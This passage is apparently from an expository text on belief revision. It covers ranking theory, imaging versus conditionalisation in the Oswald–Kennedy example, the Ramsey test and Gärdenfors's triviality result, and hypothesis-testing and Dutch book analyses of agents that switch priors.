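Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, published in 1988, removes the gap by giving the agent a complete set of numbers after each change as well as before it. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, sets it out. Each proposition has a rank r, a whole number or infinity, that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. The tautology has rank 0, the contradiction has rank infinity, and "A or B" has the lower of the ranks of A and B. The agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

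r(B | A) = r(A and B) − r(A), provided that r(A) is finite.

When the agent learns E so firmly that not-E now has rank n, the new rank of any proposition X is

r_new(X) = min( r(X | E), r(X | not-E) + n ).

This is Jeffrey's rule with addition in place of multiplication and a minimum in place of a sum. The summed penalties of the premises already form a ranking function. The table tracks the five relevant worlds, with n = 5 for both the sighting and the ring.

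| World | At first | After seeing black | After the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White bird, all premises true | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Black bird, only origin false | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Black bird, only colour rule false | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Black bird, only swan false | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black bird, only geography false | 9 | 8 | 7 |

When the agent sees that the bird is black, it subtracts 1 from the rank of every world where the bird is black and adds 5 to the rank of every world where it is white. When it then sees the ring, it subtracts 1 from the rank of every world where the bird is Swedish and adds 5 to the rank of the others. In each column, the agent believes in the world at rank 0.

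The outcome depends on how firmly the agent held the first observation. If it had held "black" with n = 1, perhaps because the light was bad, the first and third worlds would have tied at 0 after the ring, and the agent would have suspended judgement about whether it had misjudged the colour or the rule was false. With any larger n, the agent gives up the rule. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates leave this choice open, and n determines it. Ranking theory satisfies both those postulates and AGM's.

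A revision can also bring back an old belief. In Huber's example, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and she believes weather forecasts are never wrong. When she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, she stops expecting sun on Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Given the ranks Huber assigns, she stops believing that forecasts are never wrong, and without that belief she again expects sun on Wednesday.

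Huber supports the ranking rules with a theorem. Suppose an agent's strength of disbelief in a proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources it would take to overcome it. Then the agent's beliefs stay consistent and closed through every change if and only if it follows the rules. The theorem guarantees consistency, not truth. An astronomer who gave "Newton's law is false" a very high rank could have gone on believing in Vulcan without contradicting himself. An agent that uses ranks can also make a belief permanent. If it sets n to infinity, no later evidence can bring not-E back, just as no evidence can move a Bayesian from a probability of 1. Unlike probabilities, though, ranks can always leave every consistent proposition open to revision by giving it a finite value, no matter how many propositions there are.

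Stalnaker doubts that any general postulates for repeated revision can be right. In a case that Pacuit and colleagues examine, two coins lie in two boxes. Alice reports heads in box 1, and Bert reports heads in box 2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report tails in box 1 and tails in box 2, respectively. Then Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports heads in box 1. Elmer has said nothing about box 2, so the agent should go on believing Dora. But because "heads in box 1" contradicts "tails in both boxes", the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate requires the agent to return to what it believed before Carla and Dora spoke, including that the coin in box 2 is heads.

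Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example leaves out how the reports are related. If the agent treats "tails in both boxes" as a single item, it has in effect come to believe that the coins are linked, so it gives up the whole item when half of it is overturned. They build a probability model with a separate variable for each coin and each report. When the reports are independent, the model gives the intuitive answer, and a designer who thinks the witnesses influenced each other can choose different likelihoods. They do not consider this a full defence of AGM, because AGM provides no guidance on which of these details an application must include. The swan agent faces the same choice when it records the colour and the ring. If it stores them as one item, evidence against either can make it give up both.

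## The Kennedy assassination: learning a fact versus supposing one

An agent that suspects one of its premises has to work out what it would have concluded without it. This is a counterfactual question, because the agent still believes the premise when it asks. English has two ways of putting such questions, and they can have different answers. The philosopher Ernest Adams drew attention to the difference in 1970 with a pair of sentences much like these:

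- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the first sentence, because Kennedy died of gunshot wounds and somebody must have fired the shots. The second is true only if another assassin was standing by, or if Kennedy was bound to die that day for some other reason. People who think Oswald acted alone reject it. The first sentence is in the indicative mood and is about what to conclude about the actual events in Dallas if we learn that Oswald was innocent. The second is in the subjunctive and is about what would have happened if Oswald had acted differently.

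### Two ways to move probability

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to Oswald having killed Kennedy, 0.05 to someone else having done it, and 0 to nobody having done it. Let A be "Oswald did not kill Kennedy". If the agent learns A, conditionalisation gives each world w the probability

P(w | A) = P(w) / P(A) if A is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(A) is 0.05, so the probability of "someone else" rises to 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 and the probability of "nobody" stays at 0. This is the right answer for the indicative sentence.

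In 1976 the American philosopher David Lewis described another rule, imaging. It assumes that every world has one nearest world in which A is true. If A is already true in a world, that world is its own nearest. Imaging moves the whole probability of each world to its nearest A-world:

P_A(w) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v whose nearest A-world is w.

If Oswald acted alone, the nearest world in which he did not kill Kennedy is one where Kennedy survives, so the 0.95 probability moves to that world and the 0.05 stays where it was.

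| What happened | Before | After learning A | On supposing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald killed Kennedy | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else killed Kennedy | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Nobody killed Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Imaging has raised a possibility from probability 0 to 0.95, which conditionalisation can never do. Imaging also works when A has probability 0. For example, an agent certain of Oswald's guilt would move all its probability to the world where Kennedy survives.

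*On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) therefore uses a version of imaging to revise beliefs when evidence contradicts them, though only as a placeholder for whatever revision rule a designer prefers. But if an agent was certain that Oswald killed Kennedy and then learned that he didn't, imaging with the nearness ordering used above would make it certain that nobody killed Kennedy, discarding all its evidence that Kennedy was dead.

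### Where nearness comes from

According to *About Updating* (2013), most criticism of imaging concerns the idea of closeness between worlds. Overall resemblance does not work as a definition of closeness. A world in which a different gunman kills Kennedy resembles ours in almost everything that happened afterwards, including Lyndon Johnson's presidency, while a world in which Kennedy lives soon diverges from ours. If closeness meant overall resemblance, the 0.95 should go to "someone else", and the subjunctive sentence would be as probable as the indicative one.

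Lewis's assumption of a single nearest world is also doubtful, and Gärdenfors later relaxed it by allowing a world's probability to be split among several. Suppose the agent thinks there was a one in five chance that a backup gunman would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. Then a fifth of the 0.95, or 0.19, goes to "someone else", raising it to 0.24, and the remaining 0.76 goes to "nobody".

This makes the rule more flexible but less informative. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) describes a general scheme in which a distribution function specifies how each world's probability is shared among worlds. Imaging and conditionalisation are both special cases. Schwarz objects that imaging is not much of an analysis until someone specifies those shares. If each world's probability is divided among the A-worlds in proportion to their old probabilities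 given A, the result is conditionalisation. In the Kennedy case, that rule would move the whole 0.95 to "someone else".

A causal model can supply the shares. The agent holds fixed whatever did not depend on Oswald's act, such as whether a second gunman was in place, and recalculates whatever did. Gebharter (2026) proposes a causal account of supposing that justifies both conditionalisation and imaging. A causal model is a more principled basis for nearness than resemblance, but the agent then relies on that model, which may also contain a false assumption.

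### Revising beliefs and updating them

Computer scientists met the same distinction when they asked how a database should absorb new facts. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished *revision*, in which the agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, in which the world itself has changed. (Bayesians often call conditionalisation "updating", but here the word has this narrower sense.)

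The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an agent who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells the agent that the table holds a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells it that a visitor has just put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because a magazine that was already there would still be there.

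If the agent began with probability 0.5 for "book only" and 0.5 for "magazine only", revision raises "book only" to 1. Update treats each world separately. Nothing relevant changes in the book world, while in the magazine world the table now holds both. So "book only" and "both" each end up with 0.5, although "both" started at 0. This is the same calculation as imaging. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) use a probability threshold to compare the probabilistic rules with the rules for plain belief. They interpret their results as confirming that conditionalisation is the probabilistic version of revision and imaging is the probabilistic version of update.

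Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed attaching a time to each sentence, so that "There is a book on the table at noon" does not contradict anything the agent believed about the table at eleven.

Repairing a false assumption is revision in this sense, because the assumption was false all along. Neptune, for example, existed before astronomers found it in 1846. An agent that treated the discovery as an update would believe that there had been an eighth planet only since 1846, which would leave Uranus's earlier deviations from its predicted orbit unexplained.

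### The Ramsey test

If an agent accepts "if A, then B" whenever it would believe B on learning A, its conditionals are a description of how it would revise its beliefs. This idea goes back to a footnote by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and Robert Stalnaker developed it in 1968 into what philosophers call the Ramsey test. The agent adds A hypothetically to its beliefs, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and checks whether B is now among them. In AGM's notation,

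"if A, then B" belongs to K if and only if B belongs to K ∗ A.

The Ramsey test suits the indicative sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but not the subjunctive "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Gärdenfors proved that even for indicatives, the test conflicts with the AGM postulates for belief revision if the belief set itself includes conditionals.

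The proof first derives monotonicity, the property that if a belief set H contains everything in another set G, then revising H by A yields everything that revising G by A yields. If revising G by A yields B, then G contains "if A, then B" by the Ramsey test. H contains everything in G, so it contains this conditional too, and by the same test, revising H by A also yields B.

In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström uses the weather in two Swedish towns to illustrate the conflict. We can give the beliefs to three people who start with no opinion about the weather. Anna learns that it is raining in Uppsala, Björn learns that it is snowing in Lund, and Cecilia learns both. Each then revises their beliefs to include the sentence "it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund".

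1. The sentence is consistent with what Anna believes, so by Vacuity she still believes that it is raining in Uppsala.
2. It is also consistent with what Björn believes, so he still believes that it is snowing in Lund.
3. Cecilia began with everything that Anna and Björn believed. By monotonicity, she must now believe both that it is raining in Uppsala and that it is snowing in Lund.
4. By Success, she also believes that it is not doing both, so she contradicts herself. Consistency forbids this, because the new sentence is not itself a contradiction.

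Gärdenfors concluded that one must give up either the Ramsey test or Preservation, the part of Vacuity that requires an agent to keep its beliefs when new information is consistent with them. Hans Rott rejected the Ramsey test in 1986.

Isaac Levi instead rejected the assumption that conditionals belong in belief sets. On his view, a conditional is neither true nor false, so Anna can accept one without adding to the facts she shares with Cecilia, and step 3 fails. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* develops the related view that conditionals guide inference without describing anything, and constructs models in which the Ramsey test and Preservation both hold.

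In Lindström's account, conditionals can be true or false, but their meaning can vary with the speaker's belief state. Someone who knows only that Bizet was French can truly say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French," while someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian." Cecilia may share all Anna's factual beliefs without accepting every conditional that Anna accepts. Lindström proves that the Ramsey test, read this way, is compatible with Success, Consistency and Preservation. The approach also handles conditionals inside other conditionals, which Levi's version of the test cannot evaluate.

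Update avoids the contradiction by giving up Preservation. It treats each world separately, so an agent that starts with fewer open worlds never ends with more, and monotonicity holds. But the agent at the table stops believing that the table holds only one item, even though the arrival of a book was consistent with that belief.

Of these replies, Lindström's and Levi's seem closest to how people treat conditionals. In Lindström's example, someone believes that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand. If they then hear that the oak has termites, they may drop the conditional without dropping any fact. Conversely, in the Encyclopedia's example, someone who stops believing that the man in the next hotel room is deaf comes to accept that practising the trumpet at midnight would wake him. An agent that stores rules of the form "if A, then B" among its facts must therefore recheck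 them whenever it adds or removes a fact.

### Does AGM describe learning at all?

The economist Giacomo Bonanno argues that AGM may fit supposing better than learning. His paper *Supposing versus learning* uses an example from Stalnaker in which someone believes that General Smith is a shrewd judge of character, that he sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. These beliefs imply that Smith will not send Jones into battle. If the person supposes that Smith did send him, they still think Jones is a coward and would run away. If they learn that Smith really has sent him, they conclude that Jones must be brave and will not run.

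Stalnaker takes the first judgement to be about what Jones is causally disposed to do. Bonanno takes both judgements to be about belief, and says they differ in whether the believer needs an explanation. Someone who learns a surprising fact needs to explain why their old beliefs were wrong, whereas someone who supposes it "for the sake of argument" can leave the rest of their beliefs alone.

Bonanno's second example shows the difference between supposing and learning without involving causal dispositions. Bob, who has complained for years about his commute, views three houses and makes an offer on one. His friend assumes that it was house A, the nearest to Bob's work. If the friend supposes that Bob did not bid for A, the friend can keep the belief that distance mattered most and pick B, the next nearest. If the friend learns that Bob did not bid for A, the friend may doubt that belief and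 pick C because of its size.

Bonanno supports this reading with a formal semantics for AGM in which each state has a set of nearest states where the input A is true. The agent believes B after "revising" by A if, for every state it considers possible, B holds in all the nearest A-states. This means that it already believes the conditional "if A, then B". On this reading, the much-criticised Success postulate requires only that the agent believe "if A, then A", which is uncontroversial.

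This shows that one can read AGM as a theory of supposing, but it doesn't show that one must. An AGM function gives one answer to each input, so the same function cannot return B when Bob's friend supposes the input and C when he learns it. A function with the right entrenchment ordering can still describe either response on its own. Bonanno leaves open whether there is a precise way to decide if the postulates suit supposing or learning better, and what the postulates for real learning would be.

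AGM also has trouble with some suppositions. *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* considers the sentence "If nobody did kill Kennedy, then Lyndon Johnson didn't become president", which sounds absurd because everyone knows that Johnson did. AGM requires a coherent set of beliefs after any consistent input, such as "nobody killed Kennedy", but the paper argues that supposing something as a matter of fact can lead to incoherence. A defender of AGM could reply that the agent should rank worlds where Kennedy died by accident ahead of worlds where he lived, so that it still believes Johnson became president.

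Learning a fact can also provide information that supposing it does not. In a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, Lewis (1986) imagines that the KGB has made one of its agents, Ronald Reagan, president. An organisation that powerful could surely control the news, so Lewis accepts "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." But if Lewis learned that Reagan did, he would believe it, and the prediction would be false. Likewise, an agent that learns one of its assumptions is false also learns that something exposed the error, and this may bear on its other assumptions.

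### Supposing first, then learning again

Repair can use both operations, in a fixed order. The earlier agent, which was certain there was no planet beyond Uranus and gave Newton's law a prior of 0.9, can still suppose that there is such a planet. If the nearest world to each world it considered possible differs only in having the extra planet, then the probability of Newton's law stays at 0.9 after imaging.

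Under this supposition the agent learns about the odd orbit again, using the likelihoods that go with a further planet: 0.5 if Newton's law holds and 0.05 if it fails. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.45 and 0.005, so the law's probability is now about 0.99, compared with 0.15 when the agent allowed no further planet. The total probability of the orbit is 0.455 under the supposition and 0.0059 under the old assumption. The evidence therefore fits the supposition about 77 times better, which gives the agent a reason to consider adopting it that supposing a planet did not provide by itself.

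The agent has to start from the beliefs it held before it learned about the orbit. If it supposes that the planet exists but keeps its later probability of 0.15 for Newton's law, that probability doesn't change. If it then learns about the orbit a second time, the probability rises only to 0.64, because the agent has counted the same evidence twice, once with likelihoods that depended on the false assumption. An agent that keeps only its latest probabilities cannot correct this error. To do so, it needs its original prior and a record of what it observed, including any announcement it must apply again in a new model.

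## A run of heads: abandoning a prior after a surprise

The Uranus agent and the swan agent got into trouble because they had ruled out something true, but an agent can also get stuck without ruling out any observation. Suppose an agent watching a coin is certain that the coin is fair and that the tosses are independent. Every sequence of heads and tails then has a positive probability, so the agent can always conditionalise on what it sees. But after 100 heads in a row, it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on the next toss.

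The economist Weinstein starts from this coin in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010). The obvious remedy is to make the agent unsure of the coin's bias. If it spreads its probability evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, then after 100 heads it gives heads a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99. But suppose the coin instead alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. A person watching would suspect a trick, while the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. All its hypotheses treat the tosses as independent, so it counts the heads and ignores their order.

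A designer can add strict alternation to the list of hypotheses. Even with a prior of only 0.001, ten alternating tosses would raise its probability to almost three-quarters. But the coin might follow some other pattern missing from the list, such as landing in pairs or showing heads only on prime-numbered tosses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable pattern and favours the simpler ones, but no program can compute it. Weinstein compares an agent that must anticipate every pattern to a chess player who has to choose a complete strategy before the first move. Alternatively, an agent can treat its beliefs as provisional, conditionalising most of the time but occasionally discarding its prior and starting again with another.

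### A prior over priors

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, turns this idea into a definite rule, the hypothesis testing model. The agent has several priors available, a prior over priors that gives each of them a weight, and a threshold ε (0 ≤ ε < 1).

1. The agent picks the prior with the largest weight and acts on that one alone.
2. When it learns E, it looks up the probability that this prior gave to E. If the probability is above ε, the agent conditionalises as usual.
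3. If the probability is ε or lower, the agent goes back to the prior over priors and multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to E.
4. It adopts the prior with the largest product and conditionalises that prior on E.

Suppose the agent has two priors and a threshold of 0.05. One prior, with weight 0.9, treats the coin as fair. The other, with weight 0.1, treats it as landing heads 90 per cent of the time. The table compares this agent with a full Bayesian, which averages the two priors according to their current weights. In each row, the agent hears the whole sequence at once.

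| News | Fair coin: weight × probability of the news | Biased coin: weight × probability of the news | Heads next, hypothesis testing | Heads next, full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Four heads | 0.0563 | 0.0656 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Five heads | 0.0281 | 0.0590 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Heads, tails, heads, heads, tails | 0.0281 | 0.0007 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

A fair coin lands heads four times in a row with probability 1/16 (0.0625). This is above the threshold, so the agent keeps its prior and still predicts heads with probability 0.5. The biased coin is already more probable than the fair one, but the agent has not compared them. Five heads have probability 1/32 (about 0.031), which is below the threshold, so the agent makes the comparison and its prediction jumps to 0.9. The full Bayesian's prediction rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. If the Bayesian mixture is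 the standard, the agent reacts too little to four heads and too much to five.

Ortoleva meant to describe behaviour like this. The motivating example is an investor who relies on one economic model, updates it routinely, and abandons it after a financial crisis that was very unlikely under the model. Ortoleva suggests several reasons why someone might use a single model instead of averaging them all. Estimating models takes effort, people like simple theories, and a simple theory sometimes predicts better because a complex one fits the noise in past data. These reasons justify the investor's behaviour better than they do that of the agent with two coins, who has no such excuse because averaging the two models takes one line of arithmetic.

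The rule can only choose among priors the agent already has. If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails for ten tosses, the fair-coin prior fails the test, but the agent keeps it because the biased-coin prior does worse in the comparison. So this agent also misses the pattern in Weinstein's alternating coin, unless someone has given it a prior for alternation.

### Every exact sequence is improbable

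A fair coin gives every sequence of five tosses the same probability, 1/32, so the fair-coin prior falls below the threshold whatever the result, even when the tosses look ordinary. In the last row of the table, the agent rejects the fair coin, compares the two priors, and adopts the fair coin again. The agent adopts the biased coin after only one of the 32 sequences, five heads. Even with four heads and a tail, the biased coin scores only 0.0066, against 0.0281 for the fair coin.

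The test's result also depends on how detailed the news is. If the agent hears only that three of the five tosses were heads, the news has a probability of 10/32 under the fair-coin assumption, and the assumption passes.

With these two priors the rejections do little harm. The agent replaces the fair coin only if the tosses favour the biased one by more than 9 to 1, and a fair coin has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever producing evidence that misleading, however many times it is tossed. Other lists of priors are much worse. Suppose the fair coin has weight 0.4, and 32 "rigged" priors share the remaining 0.6 almost equally. Each rigged prior is certain of a different sequence of five tosses, followed by heads on the sixth. The fair coin has by far the largest single weight, so the agent starts with it. But after any five tosses, the fair coin's product is 0.4/32, or about 0.013, and the matching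 rigged prior's is about 0.019, so the agent always switches.

A bookmaker can exploit this without knowing anything about the coin. Before the first toss, the agent will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the sixth toss is heads. After the fifth toss, whatever the results so far, it is certain the sixth will be heads and will buy the ticket back for $1, so it loses 50 cents every time. Weinstein warns that an agent that takes every sequence to justify a new model is certain to be "surprised", and compares the mistake to running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The overall probability of changing models while the first one is true must stay small.

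### News that arrives in pieces

So far the agent has heard about the tosses all at once. If it watched them one by one and tested each toss separately, it would never reject the fair coin, because each result has a probability of 0.5. Luo and Qian (2022), in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*, solve this by giving the agent a separate threshold for each thing it may already have learned. In the coin example, the threshold can be the original 0.05 divided by the probability of the tosses so far, so it doubles with each head and reaches 0.8 after four. A fifth head has a probability of 0.5, which is below 0.8, so the agent switches to the biased coin, just as it does when it hears about all five heads together.

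Luo and Qian prove that the order of the messages makes no difference under this scheme, as long as the messages do not contradict one another. One of their examples can be retold with a key and three drawers. The agent is certain that the key is in drawer 1, and its second prior divides the probability equally between drawers 2 and 3. It hears "drawer 1 or 2", which changes nothing, and then "drawer 2 or 3", which rules out drawer 1. If it applied only the latest message to the second prior, it would be undecided between drawers 2 and 3, but the opposite order would have left it certain of drawer 2. Luo and Qian's agent applies both messages to the second prior, so it chooses drawer 2 in either case. To do that, it needs a record of what it heard before the surprise, as the Uranus agent did when it reconsidered the orbit.

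### Dynamic Coherence

An agent that switches priors is not dynamically consistent, since it can plan what to choose if it learns something and then choose differently once it does. Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with an axiom called Dynamic Coherence, which rules out cycles in how the agent revises its beliefs.

With a fourth drawer, the agent might hear that the key is in drawer 1, 2 or 3 and become certain that it is not in drawer 1. It might instead hear that the key is in drawer 2, 3 or 4 and become certain that it is not in drawer 4. Either message leaves only drawers 2 and 3, so the agent becomes certain that the other message is also true. Dynamic Coherence requires the probability of each remaining drawer to be the same whichever message the agent hears. The general axiom covers chains of any length. If each message would make the agent certain of the next, and the last would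 make it certain of the first, then its beliefs must be the same whichever message it hears.

Ortoleva proves that an agent that maximises expected utility before and after any news, has fixed tastes, and believes what it hears fits the hypothesis testing model if and only if it satisfies Dynamic Coherence. It can have a threshold of 0 if and only if it is also dynamically consistent. Such an agent is an ordinary Bayesian until something with probability 0 happens. It then consults its prior over priors to form new beliefs, which dynamic consistency alone would not determine.

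Weinstein objects that the axiom hardly restricts anything. If the agent always leaves some probability on every drawer that the message allows, hearing "drawer 1, 2 or 3" never makes it certain of "drawer 2, 3 or 4". No two different messages can then form a circle, so the axiom rules nothing out. The theorem also permits a threshold arbitrarily close to 1, at which nearly any news counts as a surprise.

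A hypothesis tester can respond to each message in any way, except that it can't change its mind on hearing something it was already certain of. We can build an agent with any such pattern of responses by giving every possible message its own prior, which assigns that message probability 1 and is otherwise arbitrary. The weights on these priors should be almost equal, but slightly larger for less specific messages, and the threshold should be near 1. The agent then adopts each prior when its message arrives.

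Ortoleva saw a related danger and required a unique winner at step 4, because without that condition the model would fit every agent that maximises expected utility. Weinstein argues that the condition is not enough. This seems right to me, and it matters more for a designer than for an economist describing investors. The agent in the coin example behaved sensibly because it had a short list of priors and a low threshold, and the axioms don't guarantee either of these.

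### What an occasional shift can cost

Weinstein's own approach is to let the agent change its beliefs in any way at all, then to ask how much a bookmaker can win from it for certain. Call any change of belief that departs from conditionalisation a shift. Let α be the probability, according to the agent's initial beliefs, that it will ever make one. Let M be the most it can win or lose in total, along any one course of events, on bets it makes after a shift. Weinstein proves that

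sure loss ≤ α × M.

If the agent initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to a shift and never stakes more than $1,000 in total afterwards, no Dutch book can cost it more than $10.

The proof calculates the expected value of all the bets using the agent's initial beliefs.

1. Consider a bet that the agent accepts before any shift. It has only conditionalised up to then, so a bet that looks fair or better to it at that point also has an expected value of at least zero under the initial beliefs.
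2. Bets made after a shift pay nothing unless a shift occurs. That has probability α, and the agent can then lose at most M on them, so together their expected value is no worse than −α × M.
3. The expected value of the whole set is therefore at least −α × M.
4. If the agent loses at least L whatever happens, the expected value of the set is at most −L. So L cannot exceed α × M.

Suppose that all betting with the two-coin agent ends with the sixth toss. The agent shifts only after five heads, so α is 1/32. A bookmaker pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the sixth toss is heads and is void unless the first five are heads. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for 1.25 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if the first five are heads. If any of the first five tosses is a tail, the agent loses 1.25 cents. If all five are heads, the agent collects 40 cents but then buys the ticket back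 for 90 cents, 40 more than it received, so it again loses 1.25 cents overall. The most the agent can lose on the bet it makes after the shift is the 90 cents it pays for the ticket, so Weinstein's limit is 90/32, or about 2.8 cents. The bookmaker's gain of 1.25 cents is less than half of that.

The result assumes a finite number of observations and bets, and a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that accepts any bet whose expected payoff is not negative under its current beliefs. Weinstein also assumes that the agent gives every possible sequence a positive probability, so the problem of zero-probability evidence does not arise. M must also be limited, because an agent that will stake any amount after a shift has no protection.

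The sure loss is the same size whether or not the agent's initial beliefs are true, even though five heads in a row come up in 59 per cent of cases if the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and in only 3 per cent if it is fair. Ordinary losses do depend on the coin. An agent that switches to believing the coin is biased when it is fair, then bets $1,000 on heads, can lose the whole $1,000. Weinstein regards that as a mistake about coins, not an inconsistency, and argues that an agent that worries less about small certain losses can worry more about large ones caused by a bad model. Departing from Bayesian updating may also bring gains that offset the sure loss. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayesian updating when the agent's model is wrong.

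The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent makes a bet before the shift that depends on what happens after it, and then bets again once the shift has occurred. If the agent refuses to bet on the sixth toss until it has seen the first five, no Dutch book is possible. Weinstein shows that the agent then makes the same choices as some Bayesian on all the remaining bets. In this case, that Bayesian would believe that the coin is fair unless the first five tosses are heads, and that it then becomes biased. This is a bizarre belief about a coin, and it illustrates why a simple prior that the agent may abandon can be preferable to a complicated one that it never has to abandon.

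Weinstein proposes that an agent announce each test before the data come in, so that it can limit α even though it cannot foresee which patterns will change its mind. Suppose it sees eight strictly alternating tosses and starts to suspect a trick. It keeps the fair coin for now, but decides to abandon it if the next seven tosses continue the alternation. A fair coin would do that with probability 1/128, about 0.8 per cent. If the agent's limit is 1 per cent, about 0.2 per cent remains for later tests. If the agent would keep the running total of these probabilities within the limit whatever tosses came up, its α is no larger than the limit. It can check the total as it goes, using only the tosses it actually sees. The first eight tosses must not count towards the test, since nearly any record contains some pattern that can be found afterwards.

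Weinstein's approach handles the alternating coin, which Ortoleva's rule missed because the agent thought of the new hypothesis after the tossing began. Weinstein does not explain where such hypotheses come from.

### Fallback priors for the impossible

Game theorists needed a rule for surprises long before this, because a player must know what to do after an opponent makes a move that had probability 0. David Kreps and Robert Wilson suggested that the player should turn to the second most likely hypothesis, then to the third if that fails too. In 1986 Roger Myerson defined a conditional probability system, which specifies a probability for every event given every other event that could occur, including those with probability 0. If G is part of F and F is part of E, the system must satisfy

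P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E).

When P(F | E) is positive, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule. When P(F | E) is 0, both sides are 0 and the formula does not determine P(G | F), so the system has to specify it separately.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that every conditional probability system amounts to an ordered list of priors, which they call Ordered Surprises, and that every such list produces a conditional probability system. The agent uses the first prior on the list that gives the evidence a positive probability, then conditionalises it on that evidence. The list resembles the ranks in the swan example, but has a whole probability distribution at each rank.

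Their example is a coin that may not land on a face. The first prior gives heads and tails 1/2 each. The second gives 7/8 to landing on the normal edge and 1/8 to landing on an edge that has worn thin. The third gives 1/2 to landing at each of two marked spots. The agent learns that the coin landed either on the worn edge or at one of the marked spots. The first prior gives this probability 0 and the second gives it 1/8, so the agent adopts the second and becomes certain that the coin landed on the worn edge.

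A hypothesis tester with a threshold of 0 may choose differently. Suppose it gives the three priors weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. For the same news, the second prior's product is 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, and the third's is 1/6 × 1 = 1/6. The agent chooses the marked spots because their much better fit outweighs their lower weight. Ordered Surprises is the special case in which an earlier prior always outweighs a later one unless the evidence makes the earlier one impossible. Neither choice is obviously right. The ordered list reflects the judgement that a marked spot is much more far-fetched than an edge, while the weights let a good fit make up for a far-fetched hypothesis.

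Even 100 heads in a row has positive probability under a fair coin, so an agent with a conditional probability system never moves to its second prior and keeps predicting 0.5. Dominiak and colleagues therefore consider a version with a threshold, in which the agent uses the first prior that gives the evidence a probability above ε. With ε = 0.05 and the two coins, the agent switches to the biased coin after five heads. After heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, however, neither coin gives the sequence a probability above 0.05, so the agent has no prior to use. It would need further priors to cover such a case, whereas Ortoleva's agent returns to the fair coin.

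Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, describe all these rules as moving to the nearest belief that fits the evidence. They show that hypothesis testing produces the same behaviour, given a suitable measure of distance from the old belief. As with imaging, the result then depends mostly on the choice of distance. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, applies the model to news that is not an event, such as "if A, then B" or "the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time". An agent whose current theory conflicts with such a statement uses its prior over priors to find the most likely theory that satisfies the statement.

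### How people weigh two models

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested whether people average their models, as the full Bayesian does, or pick one. The study had 300 participants in the United States. Two bags, A and B, each held six balls, some purple and some orange. Two robots proposed different ways of filling the bags, and the computer chose one robot at random, then one bag, then one ball from that bag. Participants knew both proposals and saw the colour of the ball, but did not know which robot or bag the computer had chosen. They estimated the probability that the ball came from bag A, and could win a bonus for accuracy. The screen also showed the correct estimate under each robot's proposal, so participants only had to decide how to combine the two estimates.

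In one task that Aina (2025) works through, robot P3 puts six purple balls in bag A and one in bag B, while robot V6 puts one in A and two in B. If the ball drawn is purple, the probability that it came from bag A is 86 per cent under P3 and 33 per cent under V6. P3 fits a purple ball better because it uses seven purple balls and V6 uses only three. A Bayesian therefore gives P3 a weight of 0.7 and V6 a weight of 0.3, and estimates the probability of bag A at 70 per cent. If the ball is orange, the probability of bag A is 0 under P3 and 56 per cent under V6, and V6 fits better.

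The table shows the answers that four rules would produce in this task. The last column shows how many of the answers given across all seven tasks came within two percentage points of each rule's answer.

| Rule | Bag A, after purple | Bag A, after orange | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the robot that fits the ball better | 86% | 56% | 33% |
| Give both robots equal weight | 60% | 28% | 18% |
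| Use only the robot that fits the ball worse | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Weigh the robots as a Bayesian would | 70% | 36% | 8% |

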